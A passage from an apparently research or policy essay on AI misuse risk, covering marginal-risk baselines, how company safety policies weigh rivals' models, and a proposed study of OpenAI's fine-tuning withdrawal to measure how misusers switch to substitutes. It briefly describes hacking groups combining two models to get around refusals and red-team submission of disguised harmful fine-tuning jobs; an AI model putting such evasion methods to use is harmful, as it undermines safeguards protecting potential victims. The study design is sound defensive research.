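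Neither trial compared a closed model with an open-weight one, and neither studied fine-tuning, so *r* can't be estimated from them. A trial to estimate *r* would need at least three groups: one with the internet alone, one with a fine-tuned closed model, and one with an open-weight model trained on the same data. If their success rates were 10, 20 and 16 per cent respectively, *r* would be 0.8 for the open-weight model and 0.5 for the internet.

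Detecting the difference between 20 and 16 per cent with reasonable confidence would take about 1,400 people in each group, nearly 20 times as many as Hong and colleagues had. They also counted the steps that each person completed, which gives more information from a smaller trial. Hacking is easier to study, because researchers can run fine-tuned models on simulated networks thousands of times without recruiting anyone.

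### Why marginal risk is a shifting yardstick

A provider deciding whether to restrict fine-tuning has good reason to compare its model with the alternatives. But marginal risk has a flaw as a rule for a whole industry, because each release raises the baseline for the next one. If every developer may release a model that adds up to 10 per cent to the existing risk, eight releases at that limit would raise the risk to 1.1⁸, or about 2.1, times its original level.

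The *International AI Safety Report (2025)* warns that total risk can rise gradually without anyone noticing, and recommends measuring marginal risk against a stable limit on total risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence (2025)* calls comparison with earlier releases a "slippery slope" for open-weight models in particular, because nobody can withdraw them if the total risk becomes too high. Marginal risk is still a common test. In November 2026, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommended it for open releases, but noted that most evaluations don't systematically compare models with existing ones.

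Net risk reduction has the same weakness. As open-weight models improve, *r* rises and the benefit of restricting a closed model shrinks, even if total misuse is rising sharply. A closed provider could then relax its checks, correctly reasoning that this adds little risk because open models are just as dangerous. An open developer could publish a stronger model, also correctly reasoning that this adds little risk because closed models are easy to misuse.

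An evaluation can report two figures. The first compares the restriction with the substitutes that exist now, which helps a provider decide whether to keep it. The second compares total risk with its level at a fixed date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls a fixed baseline "pre-AI" and recommends that developers state which type of baseline they use. Some developers already have fixed baselines for certain risks. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI judges help with known biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for novel weapons.

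### Policies that follow a rival's lead

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that six companies' safety policies let them take rivals' models into account, though some do so only implicitly. The table combines these findings with more recent details from Anthropic's policy.

| Company and date of policy | How other models affect its decisions |
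|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | May lower its security if public models with weaker security are about as capable |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Considers a model's added help beyond existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Meta, February 2025 | Treats a risk as critical only if the threat would not occur without its particular model |
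| Amazon, February 2025 | Considers added help beyond public research and existing tools, which may include other models |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | May justify going ahead partly by comparison with rivals, but must explain this publicly |

A company could apply the reasoning in these provisions to fine-tuning, although none of them is specifically about it. Microsoft's wording comes closest, since a strong open-weight release could make a Microsoft model look less risky.

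Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last condition would do little to restrain OpenAI if the rival were an open-weight model whose refusals anyone could remove. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that these terms may change.

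Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026 and no longer promises to follow its industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the world could become less safe. If a comparison with rivals is a major factor in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees its mission, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to say when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* favors honesty about the limits of a company's commitments over promises it won't keep, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

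Williams and colleagues set out three conditions under which weaker safeguards would leave misuse unchanged. Criminals must know about the rival's model, they must be able to switch to it easily, and using both models together must give them no advantage. The first two together mean that everyone switches, which Williams and colleagues consider questionable, especially when the switch is from a closed model to an open one. They think the third is unlikely to hold. CrowdStrike's findings support this view, since the hacking groups it identified combined Claude and DeepSeek to get around each model's refusals.

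Therefore, if a company lifts its fine-tuning restrictions because an open-weight substitute exists, it brings back the harm from everyone who had not switched to it. In the invented example, those people are mostly the casual fraudsters.

### A study of OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI's staged closing of its fine-tuning service, which ends in January 2027, is the best opportunity so far to measure switching, but its three stages are not equally useful. The July stage removed only organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model for 60 days, so it cannot have affected many active misusers. Those organisations also had eight weeks' notice and could have kept their access by sending one request to an old model. The January stage affects all remaining customers at once, but OpenAI scheduled the shutdown of several models they could train for October 2026, so some may have moved elsewhere by then.

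The May stage is the most promising to study. According to OpenAI, it took effect the day it was announced to developers, so newcomers who hadn't heard about it earlier couldn't rush to start a first job. Researchers could compare organisations that started their first job in the preceding four weeks and kept their access with organisations that uploaded training data in those weeks but hadn't started a job, and were shut out. The second group may have been less committed from the start. Comparing the equivalent groups from spring 2025, when nobody was shut out, would show how much they normally differ.

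An AI auditor like the one Egler and colleagues built could then read both groups' training files and pick out the likely misusers, with human reviewers checking its choices. For the control, researchers could use accounts at the same companies whose owners never tried to fine-tune anything. The information on where people went is scattered among many organisations:

| What to measure | Who holds the data |
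|---|---|
| Return to prompting, new accounts, later bans | OpenAI |
| Fine-tuning jobs at other closed providers | Microsoft, Google, Amazon |
| Rented training of open-weight models | Together AI, Thinking Machines and other hosts |
| Downloads of open-weight and uncensored models | Hugging Face |
| Prices and sales of stolen accounts | Security companies such as ReliaQuest |
| Losses to victims | Police, banks and national cybersecurity agencies |
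| Delays, moving costs and abandoned projects | Lawful customers, through a survey |

These organisations can't share customer records with each other, but a trusted body, such as AISI in Britain or CAISI in the United States, could match coded versions of the records. Matching names and payment details would miss anyone who used a false identity. Matching fingerprints of the training files might work better, since people who have prepared hundreds of examples will probably reuse them, although small edits could stop simple fingerprints from matching.

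Private machines would still be invisible unless police seized them. The study would therefore underestimate switching, and should report its figure as a minimum.

There may be few likely misusers, but they could be enough to estimate *s*. Suppose that OpenAI shut out 5,000 organisations in May and that 1 per cent of them had harmful training data. If researchers found 30 of those 50 using substitutes, the true share would probably lie between 46 and 74 per cent. That range is narrow enough to be useful, whereas researchers could learn almost nothing about national crime figures from 50 cases. Researchers could estimate *r* separately by training the closed model and the substitutes on the same data.

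The results would support or weaken the three positions as follows. The cut-offs are a matter of judgement, so the researchers should set them before seeing any data.

| Result | Position it would support |
|---|---|
| *s* × *r* is above 0.8 within three months | Gating mostly moves misuse |
| *s* × *r* is still below 0.5 after 18 months | Gating reduces harm even when it leaks |
| *s* × *r* starts below 0.5 and passes 0.8 after better open-weight models appear | Gating buys time |

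The second result would need support from other evidence, such as seized computers, because hidden switching would look the same as giving up. The study would also be a weak test of whether gating delays misuse. Open-weight models had overtaken GPT-4.1 long before May 2026, so people who lost access could already switch to a more capable open model. A fair test would follow people who lost access to a model that was still ahead of every open one.

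OpenAI gave commercial reasons for the withdrawal, so it is a better test of switching than a closure prompted by abuse. A company that closes a service because of abuse probably does so when misuse is unusually high, and misuse might have fallen anyway. A complete closure also ensures that no new harmful jobs get through. However, customers who already had a fine-tuned model could keep using it, so newcomers are again the better group to study.

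The withdrawal is a poor test of screening because it cut off honest and dishonest customers alike. It can't be used to estimate how many harmful jobs a filter would catch or how many legitimate ones it would refuse by mistake. Being refused may also affect people differently from losing a service along with everyone else. Some will think they have been noticed and stop, while others will learn to disguise their data.

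Measuring the effect of screening requires a separate experiment at a company that still sells fine-tuning. The company could keep its normal checks for every job and audit a random half of them more thoroughly. It would then compare how often customers in the two groups later misuse models, both on its own service and, with the matching body's help, elsewhere. At the same time, researchers could submit disguised harmful jobs to find out how many each level of checking stops.
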